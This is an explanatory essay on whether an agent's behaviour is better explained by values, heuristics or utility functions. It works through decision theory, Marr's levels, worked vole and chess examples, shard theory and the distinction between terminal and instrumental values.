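# Values, heuristics and utility functions as rival explanations of the same behaviour

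## Behaviour, utility functions, values and heuristics

People explain the behaviour of an agent (anything that picks among actions, such as a person, an animal or a computer program) in at least three ways. They may name something the agent values, as when a friend says that Anna cycles to work because she cares about her health. They may name a practical rule, or heuristic, such as that Anna cycles unless it is raining. Economists and decision theorists often use a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and show that Anna's choices are the ones with the highest expected number. All three explanations can fit the same behaviour, and it isn't obvious whether they compete or what evidence would favour one of them.

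Values and heuristics may be the same kind of thing inside an agent. Whatever makes Anna care about honesty may be the same sort of machinery as whatever makes her check the mirror before changing lanes, in which case an investigator would find no boundary between the two. This claim is empirical, and could be true of rodents and false of people. A separate, mostly mathematical claim is that many utility functions fit the same behaviour, whatever produces it, so finding one that fits reveals little about how the agent works inside.

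A vole, a mouse-like rodent, feeds in an open field and runs for its burrow when a shadow passes over. The shadow may come from a hawk or a cloud.

### The terms

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action in every situation it could face. If the only situations are "shadow" and "no shadow", and the only actions are feeding and running, there are four policies: always feed, always run, feed only under shadows, and run only under shadows, which is the vole's policy. An observer usually sees only part of a policy, because some of the situations it covers never come up in the few afternoons he spends watching the vole.

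An outcome is the result of an action, such as being fed and safe, hungry and safe, or dead. A preference is a comparison between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines preferring one option to another, roughly, as taking it to be more desirable or more choice-worthy. There is disagreement, discussed below, about whether this means a judgement in the agent's mind or only a disposition to choose.

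A utility function assigns a number, called a utility, to each outcome, such that the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Arbital's *Utility function* describes an agent whose utilities are 0 for no ice cream, 5 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate. An even chance of chocolate or nothing then has an expected utility of 4, a certain vanilla 5, and a 70% chance of chocolate 5.6, so the agent takes the 70% chance if all three are on offer. The numbers only measure how strongly the agent pursues chocolate compared with the other things it pursues, and utility is not a further substance that it eats chocolate to obtain.

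A reward function instead assigns a number to each step, which consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. The discounted sum of these rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, serves as the utility, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, three steps of feeding at a reward of 1 each add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Because a reward can depend on the action taken in a particular state, it can penalise feeding under a shadow even if the vole ends up just as fed and safe. A utility function can do this too, but only if the description of the outcome includes the shadow.

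A value is something an agent treats as worth bringing about or keeping for its own sake. A heuristic is a rule that uses little computation to link features of a situation to an action or an evaluation, without working out all the consequences. "Run from shadows" is a heuristic that gives an action, and "shadows are bad" is one that gives an evaluation. The implementation is the set of computations and physical parts that produce the behaviour, as opposed to any description of it.

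### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Why should anyone expect an agent's choices to fit a utility function at all? The best-known answer is a theorem from the 1940s by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It is a representation theorem, a proof that choices meeting certain conditions can be described as maximising a utility function. It concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The conditions are these:

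- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A for the agent, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this stays so when the agent faces each of them mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option.

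The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who would swap A for B, B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A ends up with what he started with, minus the payment, and a trader could repeat the cycle. Some people doubt continuity because it implies that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, is acceptable. Many people say they would accept no chance of death for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

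Independence is the condition that people most famously break. In one example, people choose between two options whose prizes depend on a draw from a hundred tickets. The first option pays $2,400 whatever happens. The second pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400. But many of the same people switch to the second option when the prize on tickets 35 to 100 becomes nothing, even though this change is the same for both options. The French economist Maurice Allais introduced choices of this kind in the early 1950s, and no utility function over the amounts of money fits them. The theorem's conditions therefore exclude some ordinary behaviour when outcomes are described as sums of money.

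For an agent that does meet all four conditions, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that there is a function u such that the agent ranks every lottery L by its expected utility,

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …,

where p₁ is the probability of outcome O₁, and so on. The converse holds as well: anyone who ranks lotteries in this way meets the conditions. The preferences fix u except for the choice of a zero and a unit.

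The vole example shows how utilities get their numbers. We can fix the scale by assigning 0 to being hungry and safe and 1 to being fed and safe. By continuity, some gamble between capture and food is exactly as good for the vole as going hungry in its burrow. If that gamble carries a 1 in 101 chance of capture, its expected utility must equal 0, so (1/101) × u(capture) + (100/101) × 1 = 0, and u(capture) = −100. On this scale, −100 means only that the vole is indifferent between that gamble and going hungry in safety. It doesn't follow that the vole dreads hawks a hundred times as intensely as it enjoys seeds, or that it feels any dread at all.

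The theorem establishes no more than that. Its proof starts from preferences and constructs numbers that describe them, without using any fact about how the agent arrives at those preferences.

### A description, or a working part

A utility function can be an observer's summary of what an agent chooses, or it can be a component of the agent. In the second case, some part of the agent holds or computes numbers for outcomes, and the agent's choices causally depend on those numbers. A chess program that scores positions and picks the move leading to the best score has such a component. Arbital illustrates the contrast with its ice cream example. Raising chocolate's utility from 8 to 8.1 leaves the ranking of the three options unchanged, so either function describes those choices, and the agent may not represent any utility function at all.

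The robot in Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) has become a stock example of a system whose behaviour fits a description that matches none of its components. *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* explains that the robot averages the colour values of the pixels in its camera image and, if the blue part passes a threshold, fires a laser at the corresponding spot. Its program doesn't estimate how much blue there is in the world or compare worlds with more and less of it, though anyone watching would say that the robot wants less blue. Alexander calls it "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

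*Values*, a page on agent foundations (the theoretical study of what an agent is), treats the utility function as an idealisation and says that most agents represent what they are "trying" to achieve in some other form. The weakest such form is a bare ranking of outcomes. If going left changes nothing and going right leads to something either good or bad, an agent can't work out from the ranking alone whether the risk is worth taking, but it can if it has numerical values for the outcomes. A creature that handles risk sensibly need not have numbers inside it, though, since a fixed rule can handle a recurring risk sensibly without weighing anything.

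Scholars disagree about how to interpret utility in decision theory. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic interpretation, in which utilities and degrees of belief are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, in which they merely represent preferences. Philosophers typically hold the mentalistic view and economists the behaviouristic one. Okasha argues that the mentalistic interpretation is better for describing how agents choose, but that the behaviouristic one is indispensable for saying how they ought to choose. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, disagrees with most philosophers and argues that even those who want explanations in everyday psychological terms should interpret preferences behaviourally.

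How demanding the theorem's conditions are depends on how we read "preference". If a preference is just a disposition to choose, completeness is almost automatically satisfied, because an agent facing two options will end up doing something, but it is a strong demand if a preference is a judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts, for instance, that an agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty.

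Philosophers disagree about whether one can still infer the component from the description. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representation theorems cannot tell us what an agent's degrees of belief and utilities are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grants that the derived functions may differ from the agent's actual beliefs and desires, but replies with an inference to the best explanation. If someone's preferences fit the expected utility formula, the simplest explanation is that the formula has uncovered her beliefs and desires. This reply seems to have some force for a person whose preferences are consistent across thousands of varied gambles, where the fit would otherwise be a strange coincidence, but it has almost none for a vole with two situations and two actions.

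### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis provide terms for this kind of problem. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises them, the computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementational level covers its physical form, such as neurons. "Implementation" as defined earlier is wider than Marr's third level, since it includes the algorithm. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) had listed four levels, with an extra one between the algorithm and the hardware, and described them as nearly independent.

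Marr's own example was an adding machine. The computational level describes what the machine does, which is add. The algorithmic level describes how it adds, including whether it uses Arabic, Roman or binary numerals. Machines made of different materials can run the same algorithm.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, insist on the "why", which readers often drop, and locate it in the environment. Their example is a brain circuit that turns signals about the eye's velocity into signals about its position. The circuit performs mathematical integration because the eye's change of position is the integral of its velocity, so a circuit that multiplied instead would send the eye to the wrong place.

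A utility function that an observer attributes to an agent belongs at this top level. It gives a standard by which the agent's choices are best, but doesn't specify the procedure the agent uses to make them.

### Three voles

Now build the vole in three ways.

The planning vole works out the consequences of its actions. It values food at 1, capture at −100 and running to the burrow at 0. It puts the chance of a hawk at 0.05 under a shadow and 0.001 otherwise, and assumes that a hawk, if present, will catch it before it eats. Feeding under a shadow is then worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−100) = −4.05, which is worse than running. Feeding without a shadow is worth 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−100) = 0.899, which is better than running. The break-even chance of a hawk is the 1 in 101 from before, a little under 1%, which lies between the vole's two estimates.

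The shadow-averse vole has no concept of hawks. It values food at 1 and running at 0, and it subtracts 2 for feeding under a shadow because it dislikes shadows. Feeding is therefore worth −1 under a shadow and 1 in the light.

The reflex vole evaluates nothing. A drop in brightness triggers its legs, and in the absence of a drop it goes on eating.

| | Worth of feeding, no shadow | Worth of feeding, shadow | Worth of running | No shadow | Shadow |
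|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning vole | 0.899 | −4.05 | 0 | feeds | runs |
| Shadow-averse vole | 1 | −1 | 0 | feeds | runs |
| Reflex vole | none | none | none | feeds | runs |

The last two columns are the policy, and they are the same in every row. A naturalist who records shadows and actions will get identical records for all three animals, however many years she watches. The example assumes that all three react equally quickly, since a delay might reveal which vole is planning. She could tell them apart only in circumstances that don't occur in this field.

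In Marr's terms, the three voles compute the same thing, and it is useful to compute for the same environmental reason, which is that a shadow in this field makes a hawk fifty times more likely. Only the planning vole represents that reason. The reflex vole doesn't represent hawks at all, though hawks explain why its reflex would survive in a population of voles. The three voles use different algorithms, each of which could run on neurons or wires.

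The numbers the planning vole uses to choose its actions also predict the reflex vole's behaviour perfectly, but they only describe the reflex vole, which doesn't use them. The ordinary words are easy to apply to both animals, since the planning vole values food and its life and the reflex vole follows a heuristic. The shadow-averse vole is harder to classify. It treats feeding under a shadow as bad in itself, so avoiding it is a value by the definition above. Its dislike is also a heuristic by the other definition, because it is a simple rule that links a feature of the situation to an evaluation and spares the vole any calculation about hawks.

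## The argument that values and heuristics are the same machinery

Some people suspect that real animals and people are like the shadow-averse vole throughout, and that all their values are heuristics too. The argument has three premises:

1. An agent's implementation consists of computations that push it towards some actions in some situations.
2. What we call its values and what we call its heuristics are both computations of this kind.
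3. Nothing in the computation itself marks it as a value or as a heuristic.

So the difference between a value and a heuristic must lie either in the role a computation plays in the rest of the agent or in how an observer describes it.

That "either ... or" covers a weak and a strong conclusion. On the weak reading, values and heuristics are not different kinds of component, but there may still be a fact about which is which. A load-bearing wall and a partition can be made of identical bricks, yet only the load-bearing wall holds up the roof. On the strong reading, there is no such fact. Someone who knew all the agent's parts, how they connect and what it would do in any situation could call a given computation by either name without being wrong. The strong reading needs the extra premise that a computation's role doesn't determine whether it is a value or a heuristic.

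### How a reflex could grow into a value

Shard theory provides the most detailed support for premise 2. It is an account of how people acquire values, and it emerged in 2022 from discussions of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). Its central claim is that human values are sets of heuristics that were shaped by past rewards and become active in particular contexts. A shard is a group of these heuristics that grew out of similar rewarding experiences. The theory assumes that the fine wiring of the cortex starts out mostly random, that the brain builds a model of the world by constantly predicting what it will sense next, and that inborn reward circuits strengthen whatever computations led up to a reward.

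The standard example is a baby with a pouch of apple juice. Suppose she has an inborn circuit that produces a reward when she tastes sugar while hungry. She happens to pick up a pouch and sip from it. The reward strengthens the computations that preceded the sip, and after some repetitions she has a reflex to move an arm towards a pouch when it is in the middle of her visual field. She can't yet act to get juice that she can't see.

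Some months later, her model of the world can represent a juice pouch behind her. She happens to turn round and sees the pouch, which triggers the old reflex and leads to the reward. This time the reward also strengthens turning round when her model places juice behind her. The heuristic can now activate before she sees a pouch.

She acquires a crude ability to plan in the same way. A rule like "if this movement would bring a pouch into view, make it" depends on her model's predictions, and it grows stronger because it leads to rewards. Eventually the juice shard makes her more likely to carry out any plan that her model predicts will lead to juice. Proponents of the theory call this bidding. Other shards bid for other plans, such as crawling to a friendly adult, and the brain has to settle on one, or the baby would keep turning back and forth between the adult and the juice.

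Most people would now say that she wants juice. The story supports premise 2 because a different kind of component never takes over from the reflex. It also explains how the shard comes to be directed at juice, something in the outside world. The computations that earned the reward represented juice and not the reward circuit, so those computations grew stronger. If an adult with a juice shard considers having a wire put in her brain to stimulate the reward circuit, her model predicts that she will drink less juice afterwards, and the shard inclines her against the plan.

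Shard theory can also explain why some people avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket. If their shard for sweets is most active when sweets are in sight, other shards that can plan ahead may lead them to avoid the aisle. Someone who maximised a fixed utility function over sweets and health would buy the sweets or leave them, and would have no reason to stay out of the aisle.

Proponents offer the juice story as speculation about a mechanism, and they acknowledge that an experiment on pigeons seems to conflict with their account of the sunk cost fallacy. The bidding has a parallel in the lamprey, a jawless fish. Separate regions of its brain specialise in different behaviours, such as tracking prey or fleeing a predator, and send signals to the striatum, which lets the strongest signal through. This is some evidence that very different motives can compete through the same machinery, though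 lampreys have nothing much like a commitment to honesty.

The argument also has a problem with its definition of "value". Shard theorists use the word for any contextual influence on decisions, which makes a weakness for doughnuts a value, and apparently the baby's first reflex too, so premise 2 is true by definition. If a value must be something the agent treats as worth having for its own sake, premise 2 becomes a substantial claim about people, namely that whatever makes someone care about honesty grew out of pieces like the baby's reflex and still consists of such pieces.

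Critics of shard theory have cited evidence from behaviour genetics. Twin studies put the heritability of political values, meaning the share of variation between people that is associated with genetic differences, at about 40%, and the average across 17,804 human traits at 49%. The critics think this is hard to reconcile with a cortex that learns nearly everything from scratch. Defenders reply that genes could act indirectly, for example by adjusting how different regions of the brain learn. But this dispute is about where values come from, not how brains implement them, which is the subject of premise 2. "Run from shadows" would still be a heuristic if a vole inherited it complete, and a system that learned everything from scratch might still develop a separate part for scoring outcomes. If the critics are right, the juice story is weaker evidence for premise 2, but the premise could still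 be true of a brain whose values are largely inherited.

### Friendship and chess

Caring about friends makes it hard to separate values from heuristics. Anna could calculate whether each favour for a friend benefits her, but calculating takes effort, and friends tend to notice. Suppose that helping whenever a friend asks brings her an average benefit of 2 per request. Calculating each time would let her refuse the favours that don't benefit her and raise the average to 2.5. If the effort of calculating reduces this by 0.3 and the loss of trust by another 0.4, she is left with 1.8. She does better by simply caring about her friends, even by the standard of personal advantage.

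Anna's caring about her friends is therefore a simpler substitute for a calculation, which makes it a heuristic, and it is also a very clear example of a value. It is a heuristic for personal advantage, and evolution or upbringing may have favoured it for that reason, but Anna herself needn't be pursuing her advantage. The same computation can be a heuristic by the standard of the process that shaped it and a value of the person who has it. We can still sensibly ask whether she wants her friends to do well for its own sake (terminally) or for what it leads to (instrumentally).

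A chess program makes the same point with numbers. It usually can't search to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and scores the positions where it stops. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes the usual handwritten scoring rule, or evaluation function, as a weighted sum of features of the position s,

h(s) = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + …,

where the features f include material, mobility, king safety and control of the centre, and each weight c reflects how much its feature matters.

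Suppose the program counts 1 for each pawn it is ahead and 0.1 for each legal move it has more than its opponent. After move A, one reply leaves the program a pawn up but four legal moves behind, for a score of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The other reply leaves material level and the program two legal moves behind, for −0.2. After move B, both replies leave material level, with the program ahead by three legal moves or by one, for 0.3 or 0.1. The standard search procedure, minimax, assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Move A is therefore worth −0.2 and move B 0.1, so the program plays B.

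A chess program's evaluation function is a heuristic for winning. Programmers often design it for speed at the expense of accuracy, as *Learning to Play* notes. Mobility matters in chess only because it tends to help a player win, but no part of the program represents that reason, just as no part of the shadow-averse vole represents hawks. Yet the search maximises this same function. Even checkmate typically enters the search as a very large score, which the program compares with other scores in the same way.

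Programmers can easily find the evaluation function in the program, though, and replace it. Early versions of the chess engine Stockfish used a handwritten function, which according to *Learning to Plan via Supervised Contrastive Learning and Strategic Interpolation* (2025) was limited by its designers' own knowledge of chess. Later versions keep the traditional search but replace the handwritten function with a small neural network that does the same job of scoring positions. *PAWN* (2026) counts this change among the innovations that raised the engine's estimated rating from 2747 to 3692.

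Chess programs also contain heuristics that are clearly not values, such as rules about which moves to examine first. In a plain fixed-depth search, changing these rules affects how long the program takes but not which move it plays, except when moves tie. Changing the weight on king safety can make it play a different move. A programmer can tell from the code which rules set the target of the search and which only speed it up. Values and heuristics are therefore different machinery in some agents, and anyone who claims they are the same in people needs evidence about people.

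### A diagram with its labels erased

The programmer can rely on names that someone has given to the parts of the code. Stuart Armstrong, who works on inferring what agents want, asked in a talk whether one could manage without the names. He starts with an agent whose design we know completely. Observations pass through an input device into a box labelled "knowledge". Some information also reaches a second box, labelled "preferences". The two boxes together determine an action, which changes the environment, and the agent then makes a new observation.

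Now erase the labels. Someone who has only the boxes and arrows could put "knowledge" where "preferences" used to be and the other way round, because the two boxes occupy the same kind of position in the diagram. He could also redraw the boundaries, since each box is really a piece of an algorithm with its own internal structure. Nearly the whole agent might then count as knowledge, with a sliver left over for preferences. Looking for the simplest labelling doesn't help, because a diagram with one enormous box needs fewer boundaries than a sensible one. (A theorem about separating an agent's rewards from its skill at planning turns on a similar difficulty.)

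Armstrong's example concerns knowledge and preferences, but redrawing the boundaries causes the same problem for values and heuristics. The shadow-averse vole subtracts 2 points for feeding under a shadow, and we can describe the same arithmetic in two ways. If we count the subtraction as part of the vole's preferences, the vole dislikes shadows. If we count it as part of the process that selects actions, the vole only likes food and has a safety rule that takes 2 points off risky options.

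In the discussion after the talk, Daniel Filan objected that "preferences" in this diagram could mean anything in the head that affects decisions, whereas our ordinary notion is richer. Armstrong agreed. He thought his assumptions about the arrows ruled out a huge number of labellings but still left far too many, so one would have to add more of what we know about human preferences.

Distinguishing beliefs from values seems to require only modest added assumptions, such as that beliefs are supposed to follow the evidence and preferences are supposed to change much more slowly. Without their names, the planning vole's numbers are 0.05, 0.001, 1, −100 and 0. If the vole learns from experience and spends a summer in a field where the shadows nearly always come from clouds, the 0.05 will fall and the −100 will stay where it is. That is a good reason to call the 0.05 a belief and the −100 a value.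 The label depends on how each number responds to the rest of the agent and to the world, so it isn't arbitrary, even though it can't be determined from the number alone.

This works only if the agent has a separate part for its values. In *Descriptive vs. specifiable values*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt, 2022) points out that there may be no component that is "the values". He thinks that many inbuilt things determine human behaviour, and that these don't fully make up what we call our values. He contrasts this with an agent whose utility function is a separate component, where changing the function is enough to make the agent bring about a different kind of world.

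He therefore separates two things we might want from an account of an agent's values. One is a good description of the direction in which the agent pushes the world, which is enough for helping it. The other is an explanation of what made it have those values and how to give it others. The weights in a chess program's evaluation function provide both. We often have a fair description of a person's values, but we don't know of anything like a weight on honesty that a surgeon could increase without changing anything else.

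### Values in the way people divide up their options

As tsvibt acknowledges, even an agent with a separate utility function needs a set of possible worlds to score, and it has to get its understanding of what is possible from somewhere. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that, for humans, some of the valuing happens in forming that understanding, before any scoring begins.

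Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes in keeping meat and dairy apart and has no feelings about it. But when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", which can lead her to a different lunch than asking "spicy or not?" would. Aronowitz calls this kind of division of situations and actions into coarse units a state space. She thinks Masha still partly values her former religious life, because those values survive in how Masha divides up her options.

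One could reply that a state space merely reflects what an agent values. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents. An engineer who builds robots for hedge mazes, for example, might first decide what to reward and then choose for each robot the representation that best balances results against the computation it requires. A robot that trims hedges has to represent their height, while one that just has to find the way out needs only a floor plan. We could guess each robot's purpose from its state space, but the state space contributes nothing to that purpose, since the engineer derived it from the reward.

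Aronowitz argues that human state spaces have other sources. In one experiment, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers tended to mark a new event when a moving figure changed direction, and German speakers didn't, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion. Memory research also suggests that stored divisions are slow to change, and rebuilding them whenever its values shifted would take a brain a lot of work. She concludes that the way we divide up possibilities carries information about our values that our current rewards don't contain, and that the best explanation is that it partly constitutes our valuing.

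The experiment is good evidence that divisions have sources besides current reward. It is much weaker evidence for the conclusion about values, because presumably nobody *values* starting a new event at each turn. Aronowitz says she found no attempt to test whether people's past values persist in their present state spaces, so the most important part of Masha's story is still a conjecture.

A further argument concerns what people should do when the way they sort their options doesn't fit what they value. Hamza always picks the option that he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he sorts them into single-pane and double-pane, and chooses double-pane as slightly better for birds. He knows that visibly coated windows are much safer, but he doesn't use that distinction when he plans. Aronowitz would call him ambivalent if he keeps failing to draw the distinctions that matter to birds,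 whereas most of us would say that he values birds and has thought badly about windows. On her view, he could resolve the ambivalence either by changing how he sorts things or by caring less about birds. She likes this result because it lets people learn values from the world. For example, someone who picks up his bird-loving brother's categories by habit gains a reason to start caring about birds.

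Readers who don't share that intuition about Hamza can keep the ordinary verdict. But if Aronowitz is right, premise 2 covers more than shard theory uses it for. Masha's habit of asking "meat or dairy?" is a heuristic, since it spares her from considering every possible lunch. It would also be part of her values, even though it doesn't score anything.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 isn't quite true as it stands. A vole's memory of where its burrow is doesn't push it anywhere until it combines with something else, such as alarm at a shadow. The same goes for many values. Caring about honesty doesn't push a person toward any particular action until they have beliefs about which statements are true and who is listening. We could stretch "push" to cover any influence on behaviour, but then memories and perceptions would count too, and it would no longer be interesting that values and heuristics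 both push.

Premise 2 could still be true of people and other animals, but the evidence for it is mostly a plausible story about learning. Chess programs show that it isn't true of all agents.

Whether premise 3 is true depends on how much we include in "the computation itself". A function that returns −1 when there is a shadow could be a value, a safety rule or part of a light meter, and we can't tell which from the function alone. We often can once we include its connections. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) say that goals usually steer behaviour rationally and combine with other goals and with knowledge. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and to avoid injury can form the goal of running it uninjured, and will add stretching to her training if she learns that it prevents injuries. A habit may not adjust in this way.

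Abel and Ho illustrate the difference with a rat. In one situation its goal is to reach a big cheese and a small blue one, and in another the same big cheese and a small pink one. Each goal has its own best route. If we average the two routes, the rat might walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan a route. This suggests checking whether two influences in an agent's wiring combine before planning, as goals would, or only afterwards, as recommendations about what to do. They don't offer their two properties as a strict definition, and there will be intermediate cases. The juice shard starts out as a recommendation to move an arm and ends up feeding into plans.

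All this is compatible with the weak reading. Possible support for the strong one comes from *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, in which Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is pursuing a goal. They argue this partly because different mechanisms can pursue the same goal, which makes it hard to infer an agent's goals from its internals. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

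This is weak evidence for the strong reading. A network's weights determine everything it will do, so they should contain the information about its task, and one could probably recover it by running the network on examples of both tasks. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the limits of their classifiers might explain the failure, though they favour a deeper explanation. The experiment does illustrate the modest form of premise 3, that a list of a system's parts doesn't include their purposes.

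The argument's point about how finely we describe goals seems harder to answer. Suppose a mouse runs towards a piece of cheese. Its goal might be this piece, any cheese, anything yellow or an end to its hunger. We could tell some of these apart by offering it other things. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the experimenter can design the environments and the agent is a perfect maximiser that generalises perfectly. But those assumptions exclude heuristics, and a real mouse may have nothing that distinguishes cheese from other yellow food, because it has never needed to. In that case there may be no fact about which of the two it wants. The strong reading would then be right about some details of what a mouse values, even if there is a fact about whether it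 plans its route to the cheese or follows a fixed rule.

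## Telling a value from a heuristic by changing the circumstances

People usually drop a means when it stops serving its end, but keep the end. An investigator could therefore tell the two apart by breaking the connection between them and watching what the agent stops doing.

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, describes a man who wants chocolate and puts his car keys in his pocket to drive to a supermarket a mile away. When the man hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, he takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza. The news ended his interest in the keys, the car and the drive, but he still wanted chocolate. If he had made the same trip every Friday, an onlooker would have seen the keys, the car and the chocolate together each time and couldn't have told which of them he was after.

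### Terminal and instrumental values

Yudkowsky first defines instrumental values as things that are desirable only because of their expected consequences, and terminal values as things that are desirable whatever their other consequences. Wanting to give your sister penicillin is instrumental, because you would fight to keep it from her if you thought it would kill her. Wanting her to live is terminal. But you wouldn't save her if doing so would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, and the definition would then oddly imply that you had only ever wanted her to live as a means to something else.

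He avoids this problem by using a simple mathematical agent that maximises expected utility. In this model, an outcome is a complete course of events, so "she recovers and a black hole swallows the Earth" is a separate outcome with its own low utility. Terminal values are the terms of the utility function.

This agent has no instrumental values, because its actions lead straight to complete outcomes. They return once it represents chains of events. If being in the car nearly always makes it possible to drive to the shop, the agent can save effort by looking for ways to get into the car, without following every possible sequence of actions through to the chocolate. Yudkowsky therefore regards instrumental value as a shortcut for computing plans, and thinks the agent should abandon the shortcut wherever it fails. For example, people don't rip the car door off with a steam shovel, even though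 that would get them into the car.

On this account, an instrumental value that an agent stores and reuses, such as "being in the car is good", is a heuristic as defined earlier, because it spares the agent from working out the consequences. The difference between values and heuristics therefore has a precise meaning, at least for agents that contain a utility function. Yudkowsky doubts that human brains separate the two so clearly. "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same sort of belief, and it may take someone a moment to notice that he wants less crime only for the sake of the people it harms. Asking "would you still do this if that were false?" can help tell them apart, though Yudkowsky warns that misleading dilemmas can produce wrong answers.

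The same question is useful against claims about what people secretly want. Some philosophers say that a mother who helps her son really wants the happiness of believing that he is well. If so, she should have no interest in pushing him out of the path of a lorry when doing so would kill her, since she wouldn't live to enjoy the belief. Yudkowsky imagines the philosopher replying that she did it for the feeling of importance she attached to the decision. He thinks this reply confuses the worth of an action, which the agent calculates, with the worth of its possible outcomes, which the agent uses in that calculation.

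### The voles under a cloud

The three voles from the first section all run from shadows. Suppose the hawks leave the field, so every shadow now comes from a cloud.

The planning vole runs because it estimates a 0.05 chance that a shadow is a hawk's. Suppose it bases this estimate on 100 past shadows, five of them from hawks, and updates it with each new shadow it watches from its burrow. After 200 harmless shadows the estimate is 5/300, or about 0.017. Feeding under a shadow is then worth 0.983 × 1 + 0.017 × (−100), about −0.68, so the vole still runs. Feeding breaks even after 405 harmless shadows, when the estimate reaches 1 in 101, and after one more the vole stays out and eats. A naturalist who stopped after 200 would wrongly conclude that the vole avoids shadows for their own sake. The test therefore works only if the agent has changed its mind about the connection, which needs a separate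 check.

The shadow-averse vole keeps running, because it has no belief about hawks to revise and feeding under a shadow is still worth −1 to it. The reflex vole also keeps running, because a drop in brightness still makes it run by reflex.

The rule that agents drop means and keep ends implies that avoiding shadows is an end for both of these voles. This is true of the shadow-averse vole but not of the reflex vole, which doesn't evaluate anything. So if an agent drops a behaviour, that is evidence it was a means, but if the agent keeps it, it may be an end or a habit.

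To separate these two voles, we can put the hawks back and scatter better food, worth 3 instead of 1. The shadow-averse vole now eats under a shadow, because feeding is worth 3 − 2 = 1 to it. The reflex vole still runs. The planning vole also runs, because its expected value of feeding is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × (−100) = −2.15.

| Behaviour under a shadow | Ordinary field | Hawks gone | Better food, hawks present |
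|---|---|---|---|
| Planning vole | runs | feeds, after 406 harmless shadows | runs |
| Shadow-averse vole | runs | runs | feeds |
| Reflex vole | runs | runs | runs |

The second change works because the vole that dislikes shadows can weigh that dislike against something else it wants. Abel and Ho suggest that goals combine with one another, whereas habits may not, which predicts the same difference.

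The vole's behaviour is harder to interpret if its dislike of shadows fades with experience. Suppose the dislike shrinks by 1% with every harmless shadow. After 69 of them it has fallen from 2 to just under 1, and the shadow-averse vole starts to feed, long before the planning vole does. An observer who saw only this would think the vole had worked out that the hawks were gone. The example of the man with the car keys doesn't have this problem, because he changes course as soon as he hears the news, without making a single fruitless trip. A good test should therefore change what the agent knows or wants, and then measure its behaviour before it can learn from the results.

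### Is the distinction confused?

Some people who study agency think we should stop dividing goals into terminal and instrumental ones. They compare this to dividing genes into those that help an organism reproduce and those that the organism reproduces for their own sake. No genes are terminal in this sense, but treating the genes for chlorophyll as terminal would let us predict fairly well that a plant's other genes will evolve to help pass them on. The chlorophyll genes hardly ever change because they came early, and so many later genes depend on them that evolution can't easily replace them.

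Human goals may have developed in a similar way. A child starts with a few wants and finds strategies for satisfying them, and those strategies become wants themselves, which lead to further strategies. If so, we could describe a person fully by saying which goals can overrule which others and how easily each could be replaced, without calling any of them terminal.

This story seems right for some goals. Anna may start cycling for her health and continue after learning that the fumes on her route cancel out the benefit. It fits other goals badly, since many people do a job for decades without coming to love it, and some love an activity the first time they try it. Defenders of the distinction also point out that only instrumental goals depend on beliefs. Someone who eats spinach because he thinks it is healthy may stop if he learns that it isn't, while someone who eats it for the taste doesn't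 need to believe it is healthy.

One proposal is to speak instead of managed and unmanaged goals. Suppose you want caffeine and decide on coffee, but the machine is broken, so you have tea. Getting coffee was a managed goal because it came from your wish for caffeine, which also limited what you would do for coffee and could lead you to drop the goal. If it had been unmanaged, you might have walked across town for coffee even though you already had tea. Proponents of these terms think that goals lie on a spectrum, with most near one end or the other.

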